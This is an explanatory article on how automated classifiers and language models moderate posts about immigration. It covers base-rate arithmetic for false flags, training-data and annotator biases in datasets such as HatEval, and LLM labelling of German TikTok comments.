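# Bias and Fairness in Automated Moderation of Political and Immigration-Related Speech

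## What does automated moderation do to a post about immigration?

Automated content moderation uses software to judge what people post online and to act on posts that break a platform's rules. Social networks and news sites with comment sections rely on it because people write far more than human reviewers could read. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Some of this software looks for nudity, scams or impersonation, but this section is about software that looks for abusive language. Some critics say it silences ordinary talk about immigration, race and religion, while others say it leaves real abuse of migrants and minorities online, and the same system can do both at once.

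Immigration is a difficult subject for automated moderation. People who argue about it have to name groups, often by nationality or religion, and they often propose measures that members of those groups would not welcome. Much of this is ordinary politics, but some of it is abuse that uses the same vocabulary.

### From text to action

A post that says "We should deport people who entered illegally" contains no insult or slur, and it identifies a group by how its members crossed a border. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes how a site typically uses a commercial moderation service to check a post. The site sends the text to a classifier, a model that scores it for categories such as toxicity or hate speech. The site then compares the score for each category with a threshold and acts if a score is above it.

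Suppose a model gives the post a toxicity score of 0.62. The post appears on a site with a threshold of 0.8 but is flagged on a site with a threshold of 0.6. The text and the model are the same in both cases. The outcomes differ because of the thresholds, which the company that built the model did not set.

The consequences of a high score also vary. An older version of Talk, a comment system for news sites, had a default threshold of 0.8. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* explains that a commenter who exceeds the threshold first gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scores too high, it stays hidden until a moderator accepts or rejects it. A small blog might delete everything above its threshold, while other sites send only the posts that score close to it to human reviewers. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech. Meta's *How enforcement technology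 works* (2022) explains that a different system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Demotion means that fewer people see the post, and Meta's *Taking action* states that the company often demotes content that does not quite meet the standard for removal. So our post can be removed, shown to fewer people, sent to human review or left alone, and a count of deletions alone would miss some of these outcomes.

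Documentation for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, defines the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute in question, according to a passage quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion. A score of 0.9 rather than 0.6 therefore means that a reader is more likely to find the comment toxic, not that the comment is worse. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to that company's classification service, likewise defines the service's scores as the model's confidence, and advises developers to treat them as signals and not as automatic blocking decisions. The guide adds that OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on particular scores may need recalibrating. A site that leaves its threshold unchanged for a year may end up blocking different posts.

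A toxicity classifier can score political criticism higher than a personal insult. Maiorova and Hadi P (2025) ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on about 337,000 comments on political TikTok posts. "They would only be deporting brown, black, and gay people", which reads as a criticism of deportation, scored 0.7. "If she were able to read she could have prepared better" scored 0.0005. A site with a threshold of 0.6 would hold the first comment and publish the second. The researchers picked their examples by hand, so these scores do not show how often this happens.

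### Rude, hateful, or both

Part of the oddity comes from what the model measures. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. This definition concerns manners and their effect on a conversation, and does not mention groups.

Hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people for a characteristic such as race, religion or national origin. Laws, platforms and datasets define it differently, but they share the idea of a protected characteristic, a trait for which people may not be attacked. Meta's *Hateful conduct* defines the offence as a direct attack on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", because of such a trait, so under a rule like this even a vicious attack on a government department is not hate speech.

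Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, tested whether the two properties come apart in talk about immigration specifically. They collected just over 40,000 tweets on the subject from the United States and Britain and had trained students label each one for two separate things. Incivility covered profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination. Intolerance covered discrimination and hostility towards groups. One tweet in the set is a two-word obscenity aimed at ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It is as rude as a tweet can be, and its target is an institution. The dataset has 10,437 tweets with the discrimination label and only 4,074 with the profanity label, so most of the discriminatory tweets contained no swearing. (These counts are no guide to how common either is on Twitter, because the team deliberately oversampled tweets that Perspective scored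 as toxic. If anything that should have pulled in more swearing.)

The opposite case, hatred in polite language, appears in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written test set that Hartmann and colleagues used. One of its sentences states, in the neutral language of statistics, that a person's worth correlates with the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur for a model to detect. The political scientist Patricia Rossini argues that the distinction between rudeness and intolerance matters for democracy as well as for measurement. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a paper on moderating images and text together, summarises her evidence that rudeness can occur even in productive political discussion, while intolerance attacks rights, identities or pluralism. A site that removes posts for toxicity is therefore enforcing politeness, regardless of its published rules on hate.

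Our example post is neither rude nor, on most definitions, hateful, but definitions differ in how they treat migrants. OpenAI's "hate" category lists nationality, race, ethnicity and religion, among other grounds, but not immigration status. Hateful content about a group outside the list counts as harassment. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its Azure AI Content Safety service explicitly lists immigration status. Meta protects migrants only from the most severe attacks and allows criticism of immigration policy, while YouTube's *Hate speech policy* treats immigration status the same way as religion. An insult aimed at "illegal immigrants" can therefore count as hate speech under one definition but not another, even when models apply both definitions correctly.

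### The kinds of system in use

Perspective API and Detoxify are trained classifiers. Developers build such a model by collecting many comments, having people label them, and adjusting the model until its scores match the labels. The model learns from these examples rather than from a written rule, so its working definition of toxicity is whatever pattern separates the comments labeled toxic from the rest.

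The best-known case is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw offers it free to publishers in 18 languages but will close it on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Besides toxicity, it scores attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and "identity attack", which is the closest of them to hate speech. The *New York Times* and Vox Media have used it, and in 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers have also used it heavily to measure toxicity, sometimes treating its scores as the truth about how toxic a website is, so its errors have affected published research as well as comment sections.

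A moderation endpoint is a ready-made classification service that an AI company offers to developers. OpenAI's is free, takes text or images, and returns a yes-or-no flag along with scores in thirteen categories. The boundary with the previous kind is blurry, since Perspective is also ready-made. The categories come with the service, so a developer who wants "hate" to include immigration status cannot edit OpenAI's definition and can only change the thresholds or add a second check.

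A developer can change the definition with a policy prompt, which gives a language model the platform's rules in ordinary language together with the post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model built for this. The model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A forum could write that calls to change or enforce immigration law are allowed and calls to expel people for their religion are not, and the model would receive both rules with our post. OpenAI warns in the accompanying technical report, *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, that the model can take a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

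Large platforms mix these methods and are shifting towards the newer ones. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where new systems have consistently outperformed the existing ones in testing, and says people will keep making the most complex and high-impact decisions.

### Counting the mistakes

Any of these systems can flag a post that the platform's rules allow (a false positive), which leads to over-moderation if the platform acts on the flag, or miss a post that the rules forbid (a false negative), which is under-moderation. Because rules differ between platforms, deleting the same post may be an error on one and correct enforcement on another.

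The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many posts break the rule, which has nothing to do with the model. If 2% of 1,000,000 posts break the rule, there are 20,000 bad posts and 980,000 permitted ones. A system that catches 80% of the bad posts flags 16,000 and misses 4,000. Even if it flags only 1% of the permitted posts, that adds 9,800 wrong flags. The system then flags 25,800 posts in total, and about 38% of those flags are wrong.

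The 1% is the false positive rate, the share of permitted posts that a system flags. Suppose the rate is 3% for posts on one subject, say immigration, and nothing else changes. In a million posts on that subject, the system flags 29,400 permitted posts and the same 16,000 bad ones, so about 65% of its flags are wrong, up from less than half at the 1% rate.

In general, if $p$ is the share of posts that break the rule, $c$ the share of those that the system catches, and $f$ the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are wrong is

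$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+cp}$$

When $p$ is small, the permitted posts swamp everything else. And $p$ does seem to be small. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, drew random samples totalling 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each tweet. Hate speech averaged 0.7% and stayed below 2% in every sample. The lower figure makes the sums a good deal worse:

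| Posts that break the rule | False positive rate | Correct flags per million posts | Wrong flags per million posts | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 16,000 | 9,800 | 38% |
| 2% | 3% | 16,000 | 29,400 | 65% |
| 0.7% | 1% | 5,600 | 9,930 | 64% |
| 0.7% | 3% | 5,600 | 29,790 | 84% |

Hate speech may well be more common in posts about immigration than in a random sample of tweets, so the last two rows are probably too pessimistic for this subject.

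The same arithmetic explains why published test results can make a classifier look more reliable than it would be on a platform. Researchers often use test sets that are half hateful and half harmless. On one such set of long news-site comments, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless comments and missed 20.9% of hateful ones, so about 4% of its flags were wrong. With the same error rates on a platform where 2% of posts break the rule, about 67% of its flags would be wrong.

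Tonneau and colleagues observed a drop of this kind directly. They used average precision, which summarises the share of a model's flags that are correct across all possible thresholds. Averaged over the models they tried, it was 87.2% on a suite of short hand-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on their random tweets. The rarity of hateful tweets accounts for some of that fall, but the models also confused offensiveness with hate. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were merely offensive. The labellers judged other high-scoring tweets neutral, including a remark that "emigration is a catastrophy". The models were publicly available in August 2024 and included two small language models. Stronger systems have appeared since, but while better models can lower $f$ and raise $c$, they cannot change $p$.

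A site that lowers its threshold for flagging posts catches more hatred but also blocks more innocent people. On ToxiGen, a dataset whose hateful sentences are mostly polite, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Yet a randomly chosen hateful sentence from that set scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. The model ranked the sentences fairly well, but the threshold was too high for this material.

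Meta's own figures look far better than the worked case. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removed content that broke the rules, and its latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures are compatible with the worked case because Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, and with a false positive rate of 0.1%, only 6% of flags in the worked case would be wrong. But the averages pool all policies, so precision for hate speech, where small changes of wording matter a great deal, could be well below 91% without the total showing it. They also leave out abuse that Meta never removed.

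### Three complaints that share the word "bias"

None of these totals shows whose posts were moderated incorrectly. People who call moderation biased may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

One complaint is that automated moderation flags posts more often when they mention a group. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that examines automated systems, reported in *Automated moderation tool from Google* that Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, and the same sentence with "French man" 3%. This pair changes race, sex and nationality together, so it cannot show which of them affected the score. A counterfactual test can establish the effect of mentioning a group by changing only the group named in a sentence and comparing the scores. The test doesn't require information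 about who writes which posts, but the sentences must mean the same thing after the swap, and researchers must check whether the difference in scores is large enough to move real posts over a threshold.

A different complaint is that automated moderation flags posts *written by* members of a group more often, whatever the posts are about. If a classifier gives higher scores to features of African-American English, it may flag a Black user's post about football even when the post names no group. Swapping group names in invented sentences will not detect this problem. Researchers need to compare false positive rates between groups of authors, which requires real posts, a sound way to know or estimate which group each author belongs to, and independent judgements of which posts broke the rule.

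The political complaint is that posts on one side attract more flags. Raw counts of removals or suspensions prove little about this, since one side may break the rule more often or write more about subjects the classifier handles badly. Viewpoint bias in the strict sense means different treatment of posts that differ in political position but are alike in every respect the rule makes relevant. For example, "We should deport people who entered illegally" and "We should legalise people who entered illegally" name the same people. If the phrase "entered illegally" raises the score, it affects both posts, and the fault lies in how the model treats the mention of a group. If only the first post's score rises, political position looks like the cause, but the word "deport" alone may be responsible. Telling the two apart would take many such pairs, in varied wording, with someone checking each post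 against the rule.

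## Why would a classifier learn to treat talk of immigrants as hateful?

A word like "deport" can raise a post's hate score even though no developer marked the word as hateful. If most of the training comments that mention immigrants are labeled "hateful", the model can match many labels by raising the score whenever immigrants come up, and it will later do the same to a harmless post. This pattern can come from the choice of comments or from the people who label them. The evidence is stronger for the choice of comments, because researchers have changed the data and seen the errors change.

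### Which comments the model sees

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) investigated a toxicity classifier at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, they counted how often each of 51 identity terms (words that name a group) occurred. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

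Those percentages make the word a strong predictor of toxicity, even though they are small. About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test set, which came from the same source, were toxic. If the training comments had a similar share, roughly 640 of them contained "gay" and about 370 of those, or 58%, were toxic. If a model had only that word to go on, its best guess would be "toxic".

Dixon and colleagues used a type of neural network that can take surrounding words into account. But a model learns to use context only if ignoring it leads to mistakes during training, and for that the data must include plenty of harmless comments with the same word. This dataset had too few. Length probably made the bias worse, since toxic comments tend to be short, and "I am a gay man" is short too. The team tested the explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages that contained the affected terms. This reduced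 the bias, while adding the same number of random passages did not.

It is less clear how far this applies to immigration. The team published counts for thirteen terms, and "immigrant" is not one of them. "Muslim" appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments, so on the same assumption about a fifth of the comments containing it were toxic, twice the average. But only about 130 comments contained the word, about 25 of them toxic, which is not much for a model to learn from. "Islam" and "black" were only slightly over-represented in toxic comments.

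The Wikipedia comments were at least close to a random sample. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six often-cited datasets and found that none was purely random, because random sampling requires so much labelling. Estimates of the share of tweets that are abusive run from 0.1% to 3%, so a team that wants 1,000 abusive examples from a random sample might have to label between 33,000 and a million tweets. Some teams start with a random sample and add extra material, for example from users whom moderators have blocked. Others skip the random sample and use search terms or topics that tend to attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues mainly criticise this second approach.

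Their main example is a set of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, at the time the most popular dataset for this kind of work. The search terms had brought in many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, many of them sexist. As a result, "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse. In a Twitter dataset sampled more randomly, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults.

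Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on the football-heavy data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive. Even if the classifier caught all the abusive tweets, it also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless ones.

Since nobody sets out to suppress talk about football, this case shows that a search strategy alone can produce the error, without any prejudice by the labellers. The same strategy does more harm when the topic is a minority. In another of the six datasets, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a third, made from Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse, ordinary Arabic names such as Azan and Nahid were strongly associated with abuse. In Waseem and Hovy's data, 99% of the racist tweets came from a single account,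 called "Vile Islam", so a classifier trained on those tweets may mostly be learning one person's style and subjects.

These faults are easy to miss because researchers usually test a classifier on held-out posts from the same collection, where shortcuts learned in training still work. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of abuse caught, of about 80 out of 100 on its own dataset but 53 to 62 on the other five. (When Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on one dataset built from a near-random sample and tested it on another, it scored about 85.) Some of the drop may reflect differences between websites or between definitions of abuse. The football test doesn't have this problem, since both the training tweets and the new ones came from Twitter.

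### One slogan, two labels

The best-documented immigration example is HatEval, a 2019 competition to detect hate speech against immigrants and women. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) describes its dataset of 19,600 tweets, 13,000 of them in English. The researchers searched for neutral words such as "migrant" and "refugee", insults, and partisan hashtags such as "#buildthatwall". They also downloaded the histories of people they had identified as haters and monitored the accounts of likely victims. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, two experts added their own labels, and the majority decided the final label. Only about 10% of the labelled tweets were hateful, so the researchers over-represented them in the final dataset.

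In *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection*, Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020) investigated why competitors in English did badly. They counted how often certain phrases were labelled hateful in the tweets used for training and validation (tuning a model before the final test) and in the test tweets. "Build the wall", the demand for a barrier on the US border with Mexico, was labelled hateful in 97% of cases in the training data and 35% in the test data. The share for "MAGA", short for Donald Trump's slogan "Make America great again", fell almost as far.

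Odds make the size of the change easier to see. Overall, 42% of the tweets were hateful, so the odds that a random tweet is hateful are 42 to 58, or 0.72. For training tweets that contain the wall phrase, the odds are 97 to 3, or about 32. The phrase therefore multiplies the odds by about 45 in training and by about 0.74 in the test set:

$$\frac{0.97/0.03}{0.42/0.58}\approx 45 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.35/0.65}{0.42/0.58}\approx 0.74$$

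By Bayes' rule, this multiplier also equals the share of hateful tweets that contain the phrase divided by the share of harmless tweets that do. In the test set it is below 1, so the phrase is a little more common in harmless tweets.

| Phrase | Hateful in training and validation | Hateful in test | Odds multiplier, training | Odds multiplier, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "build the/that wall" | 97% | 35% | 45 | 0.74 |
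| "illegal aliens" | 89% | 33% | 11 | 0.68 |
| "MAGA" | 88% | 29% | 10 | 0.56 |

A model that has learned the training odds starts at 32 to 1 in favor of "hateful" for any tweet with the wall phrase. The tweet's few other words would have to reduce those odds by a factor of 32 just to make them even. On the test tweets, the phrase should have lowered the model's score slightly.

Stappen and colleagues trained a simple neural network on the original data as a baseline. On the test set it caught 94% of the hateful tweets (its recall), but only 43% of the tweets it flagged were hateful (its precision). It wrongly flagged 1,564 of the 2,971 test tweets. They do not give a false positive rate, but it follows from these numbers:

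- The 1,564 wrong flags are 57% of all flags, so there were about 2,744 flags, of which about 1,180 were correct.
- Those 1,180 tweets are 94% of the hateful ones, so about 1,255 test tweets were hateful and about 1,716 were not.
- The model flagged 1,564 of those 1,716 harmless tweets, a false positive rate of roughly 91%.

The baseline had a precision of 43%, only slightly better than the 42% it would have had by flagging every tweet. Eighty percent of its false positives contained the word "bitch" or at least one of the three phrases in the table.

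More successful models made the same kind of mistake. Basile and colleagues looked at the three best English entries in the competition and found 569 test tweets that all three got wrong. Of these, 507 were harmless tweets that the systems flagged. That is about 29% of the harmless tweets in the test set, so each of the three systems had a false positive rate of at least that.

Ishmam (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women*, counted only the hashtag versions of the wall slogan and got nearly the same result: 98% of the tweets containing them were labelled hateful in the training set, compared with 35% in the test set. Annotators labelled one test tweet, "this needs to go viral please rt #buildthatwall", as not hateful, but Ishmam's classifier gave it an 86% probability of being hateful, mostly because of the hashtag. The classifier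 also gave "build the wall" more weight than "are not welcome".

The three top entries also missed real hostility. They flagged a slogan about a wall but not a tweet that said there are "NO INNOCENT people in detention centres" and added "#SendThemBack". Basile and colleagues suggest that the negation caused the error.

The 91% is very weak evidence of how often real platforms flag people who want a border wall. Stappen and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the training and test tweets. They suspect that the organisers collected the test tweets separately, perhaps at a different time or on different themes. The average entry scored 0.68 on the competition's F1 measure in Spanish but 0.45 in English, which fits this suspicion. The English figures therefore show what the mechanism can do when conditions change sharply between training and use. A platform that keeps retraining on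 its own posts should see smaller shifts, although a slogan can still start to appear in different kinds of posts after an election.

To address this, Stappen and colleagues pooled the English tweets and split them again so that each phrase had a similar mix of labels in every part. The F1 of one of their better models rose from about 61 to 69. The new split makes the test fairer to the models, but it doesn't show that they interpret the slogan any better, because the new test tweets share whatever peculiarities the training tweets have, which is also what hid the football problem.

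It's also possible that the labelling changed while the tweets stayed much the same. Ishmam reports that tweets similar to the misclassified ones were labelled hateful in the training set. The phrase counts alone can't distinguish a change in the tweets from a change in the annotators' standards.

### Who does the labelling

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines how people's beliefs relate to what they call toxic. In the larger of its two experiments, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five only contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard psychological scale for racist beliefs.

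On the anti-Black posts, people with higher scores on the racist-beliefs scale gave lower racism ratings. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. More conservative people also gave lower ratings (−0.44), while people who thought that hate speech does harm gave higher ones (0.53). Black participants rated the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

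Part of the −0.57 may be a matter of definition. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one of the "anti-Black" posts asks why there is no white history month. Someone who agrees with the statements on the scale will hardly find that post racist. The correlation with conservatism is less open to this objection, but it was also less stable. In the other experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post, which is closer to how researchers build a real dataset. There the racist-beliefs scale still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, though more weakly, and the team reports no significant relationship with political leaning for those posts. (Conservatives did give higher ratings to posts in African American English, which matters for how classifiers treat Black users.)

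The pattern reversed for swearing. More conservative participants found the vulgar posts more offensive (a correlation of 0.17), as did those who valued tradition (0.25). So annotators' politics can lead them to label a post as more or less offensive, depending on what is in it.

Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of people low on it (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. If the difference is real, Perspective's errors on anti-Black posts would tend to leave abuse online.

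None of these posts was about immigration. Sap and colleagues mention that some dataset builders deliberately recruited liberal annotators. Such annotators might label more posts against immigration as hateful, but that is a guess by analogy with anti-Black posts, and an experiment with immigration posts could come out differently.

A modest difference between annotators can have a large effect once a majority vote turns their opinions into a single label. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of liberal annotators and 40% of conservative ones would call a certain kind of post hateful. In a pool that is 70% liberal, 61% of annotators would call it hateful, compared with 49% in a pool that is 70% conservative. With five votes per post, the majority would label about 70% of such posts hateful in the liberal pool and 48% in the conservative one. A model that predicts the more common label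 would then flag all of these posts if it learned from the liberal pool and none if it learned from the conservative pool.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) examined the make-up of such pools on a far larger scale. They used an existing dataset in which 16,221 American crowd workers judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with about five people per comment. Each worker rated how toxic a comment was, then chose whether it should stay up or come down, or answered "depends on the context". The workers chose removal in 15% of their judgements.

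Their statistical model compares people who read the same comment, so it can use only the comments on which people disagreed about removal. On those comments, the probability of asking for removal was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men, and 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 0.31 for others. Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents were all more likely to ask for removal than white respondents. Most of these gaps are small compared with the disagreement between individuals. Respondents' agreement about removal was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and the three-percentage-point gap between men and women can account for only a little of the disagreement.

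Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by drawing 20-person teams with a chosen demographic mix and letting one team member who had rated a comment decide whether to remove it. They repeated this 2,000 times for each mix. For each group of users, they calculated how much the group's average toxicity rating fell after the removals. For example, if women's average rating was 1.0 for all the comments and 0.8 for those that remained, the reduction for women was 20%.

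The reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12% as the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%. A pool that matched the US population gave women a reduction of 17.5% and men 14.9%, while one that matched Reddit's mostly male moderators gave women 12.1% and men 15.0%. Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, in all four of the realistic pools that Chen and Lee tried, including the one that matched the population. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did not reach the level of other users until they made up about 40% of the pool.

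There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, each comment has only about five ratings, so a group's average may rest on one person's rating, and the simulation may have picked that same person to decide on removal. The method itself probably produces some of the advantage that each group gets from its own moderators. The pattern persisted when Chen and Lee had several moderators vote, using a model to estimate the missing decisions, so it is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. Second, the measure counts only what users gain from removals, so a pool of moderators that removed a great deal of permitted speech could score very well.

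In the paper's supplement, Chen and Lee report that, contrary to the usual picture, liberals had about 25% lower odds of asking for removal than conservatives who read the same comment. The difference vanished once they accounted for how toxic each person found the comment, so conservatives seem to have asked for more removal because they saw more toxicity. The comments were a broad selection of rude and contested material, which would include a lot of swearing, and Sap and colleagues had found that conservatives mind swearing more. If swearing explains the difference, conservative annotators might be more inclined than liberal ones to flag the obscenity aimed at ICE that Bianchi and colleagues collected, and less inclined to flag a polite sentence about migrants being inferior.

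### How far apart are the parties?

Surveys that ask people directly about hate speech suggest that labels for it reflect more than politics, though the annotator studies alone could imply otherwise. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans in December 2023 to imagine running a social media platform. Each participant read four descriptions of users who had posted objectionable things about a group, and decided whether to remove the posts and whether to deactivate the account. The researchers randomly varied the target (Black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people), the user's party and position in society, and the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement.

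Majorities chose to remove posts whichever group was the target, from 54.6% for posts about white people to 60.4% for posts about Black people. Both Republicans and Democrats put a higher priority on removing posts against Black and Jewish people than posts against white people. Both were more willing to remove posts with more severe language, and neither treated posts from the other party more harshly. But each party misjudged the other. Democrats, for example, underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts against Black people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove posts against white people.

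The parties did disagree about how much to remove. Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to choose removal for most kinds of post, and 24.9 points more likely for dehumanising language. The gap runs in the opposite direction in Chen and Lee's data, which makes sense if the parties react differently to attacks on groups than to general rudeness.

This agreement may not carry over to the annotation of posts about immigrants. Participants read descriptions that already specified how severe the language was, whereas an annotator has to decide whether "build the wall" is criticism, dehumanisation or neither. People who agree about what to do with dehumanising posts may still disagree about which posts are dehumanising. The survey also did not ask about immigrants. The parties' priorities clearly differed on only one target, Palestinians. Democrats put posts against them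 ahead of posts against white people, and Republicans did not. The war between Israel and Hamas had begun two months before the survey. If agreement is weaker when a group is at the centre of a current political dispute, immigrants may be a difficult case too.

Democrats and Republicans can disagree about removing content even when they agree that it is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans false news headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted the platform to remove a headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34%. In about a fifth of responses, people still rated the headline as accurate. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only people who accepted that the headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice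 as likely to want it removed. Republicans were more than twice as likely to regard removal as censorship (65% against 29%).

Democrats, but not Republicans, also favoured their own side slightly. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped Democrats, while Republicans wanted to remove 34% of each. The researchers estimated that a little over 60% of the gap in Democrats' answers arose because they were more likely to believe headlines that suited them. The parties disagreed mostly about whether platforms should remove false content at all.

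That study was about misinformation, and its percentages don't transfer to hate speech. But its distinction matters for anyone who collects labels, because "Is this post hateful?" and "Should this post come down?" are different questions. HatEval's annotators worked from a definition of hate speech and a list of examples. Chen and Lee's respondents answered the question about removal without being shown a platform rule. A classifier trained on answers about removal would also learn the annotators' views on free speech, and a site that used its scores would enforce those views along with its written rule on migrants.

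## Can these systems tell criticism of immigration policy from hostility to immigrants?

They often can, but they still flag a good deal of policy criticism. In the most detailed study, a language model wrongly flagged about 15% of the comments that people did not consider hostile to immigrants, and nearly three quarters of those about border control. Some of this is model error, and some comes from written definitions of hostility that include policy positions, such as support for deportation.

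The distinction depends on what a post attacks. "The government lost control of the border" attacks a government, while "Most of those who 'immigrate' don't work", a comment from the study, makes a claim about people. "We should deport people who entered illegally" is harder to classify because it proposes a policy whose effects fall entirely on a group of people, and there may be no agreed label for a system to match.

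### One question or two

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected comments from the official TikTok accounts of six German political parties, posted between January 2024 and September 2025. After removing duplicates, empty comments and those in other languages, they had 277,902. A language model identified 25,974 that discussed immigration, and six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of those.

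In an early trial, the team had simply asked ten people whether each comment was anti-immigrant. Their agreement was only 0.175, where 0 is chance. The researchers read through the answers and concluded that people were drawing the line between policy criticism and hostility to a group in different places. They therefore split the judgement into two questions:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
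2. Does it portray these groups negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, deportation rhetoric or blame for social or economic problems?

A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if the answer to both questions is yes. For an attack on a minister's asylum policy, the answer should be yes to the first question and no to the second.

The team put the same two questions to language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the 25,974 comments anti-immigrant. When the researchers asked for the label in a single question, it labelled 30.2%, about 2,200 more comments. Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download, labelled 30.6% anti-immigrant even with two questions.

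Hakimi and colleagues attribute the extra flags to a shortcut. With one question, GPT-5.2 seems to rely on two cues that often occur together in hostile comments, immigration vocabulary and a negative tone, so it flags a comment even when the negative tone is aimed at a politician or a policy. For example, it wrongly flagged "Who caused this in 2015?", a comment that blames politicians for the opening of Germany's border that year. The second question prevents this shortcut because the model has to assess separately whether the comment portrays immigrants negatively.

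That explanation is plausible, but the two prompts also differed in content. The single-question prompt told the model to count "opposition towards immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, or immigration policies", so a model that flagged criticism of asylum policy was following its instructions. The two-question prompt left this clause out, gave its guidelines in German instead of English, and asked for a sentence of reasoning with each answer. Presentation alone can also matter. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) compared two ways of presenting a moderation policy and found that accuracy on hate differed by about five points, although average accuracy barely changed. To isolate the effect of splitting the question, the team would have needed to use the same definition in both prompts.

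### Wrong flags and missed hostility

GPT-5.2's 21.8% looks like a close match for human judgement, since people labelled 21.7% of the 1,200 comments in the test set anti-immigrant. But the two figures describe different material. The researchers chose the 5,000 comments for human labelling so that about 40% would be ones the single-question version had flagged, compared with 30.2% in the full pool. People agreed with 49% of those flags, and it follows from the other totals that they called about 5% of the unflagged comments anti-immigrant. In the full pool, these rates would give a human share of

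$$0.302\times 0.49+0.698\times 0.053\approx 0.185$$

or 18 to 19%, somewhat below the model's 21.8%.

A fairer comparison uses the same 5,000 comments for both. People labelled 1,140 of them anti-immigrant, GPT-5.2 with two questions labelled 1,405, and they disagreed about 870. Wrong flags must therefore outnumber misses by 265, and together they must make 870, which gives about 570 wrong flags and 300 misses. The same calculation works for the other versions:

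| Model and prompt | Comments flagged | Agreement with people | Non-hostile comments flagged | Hostile comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 82.6% | 15% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 76.0% | 27% | 15% |
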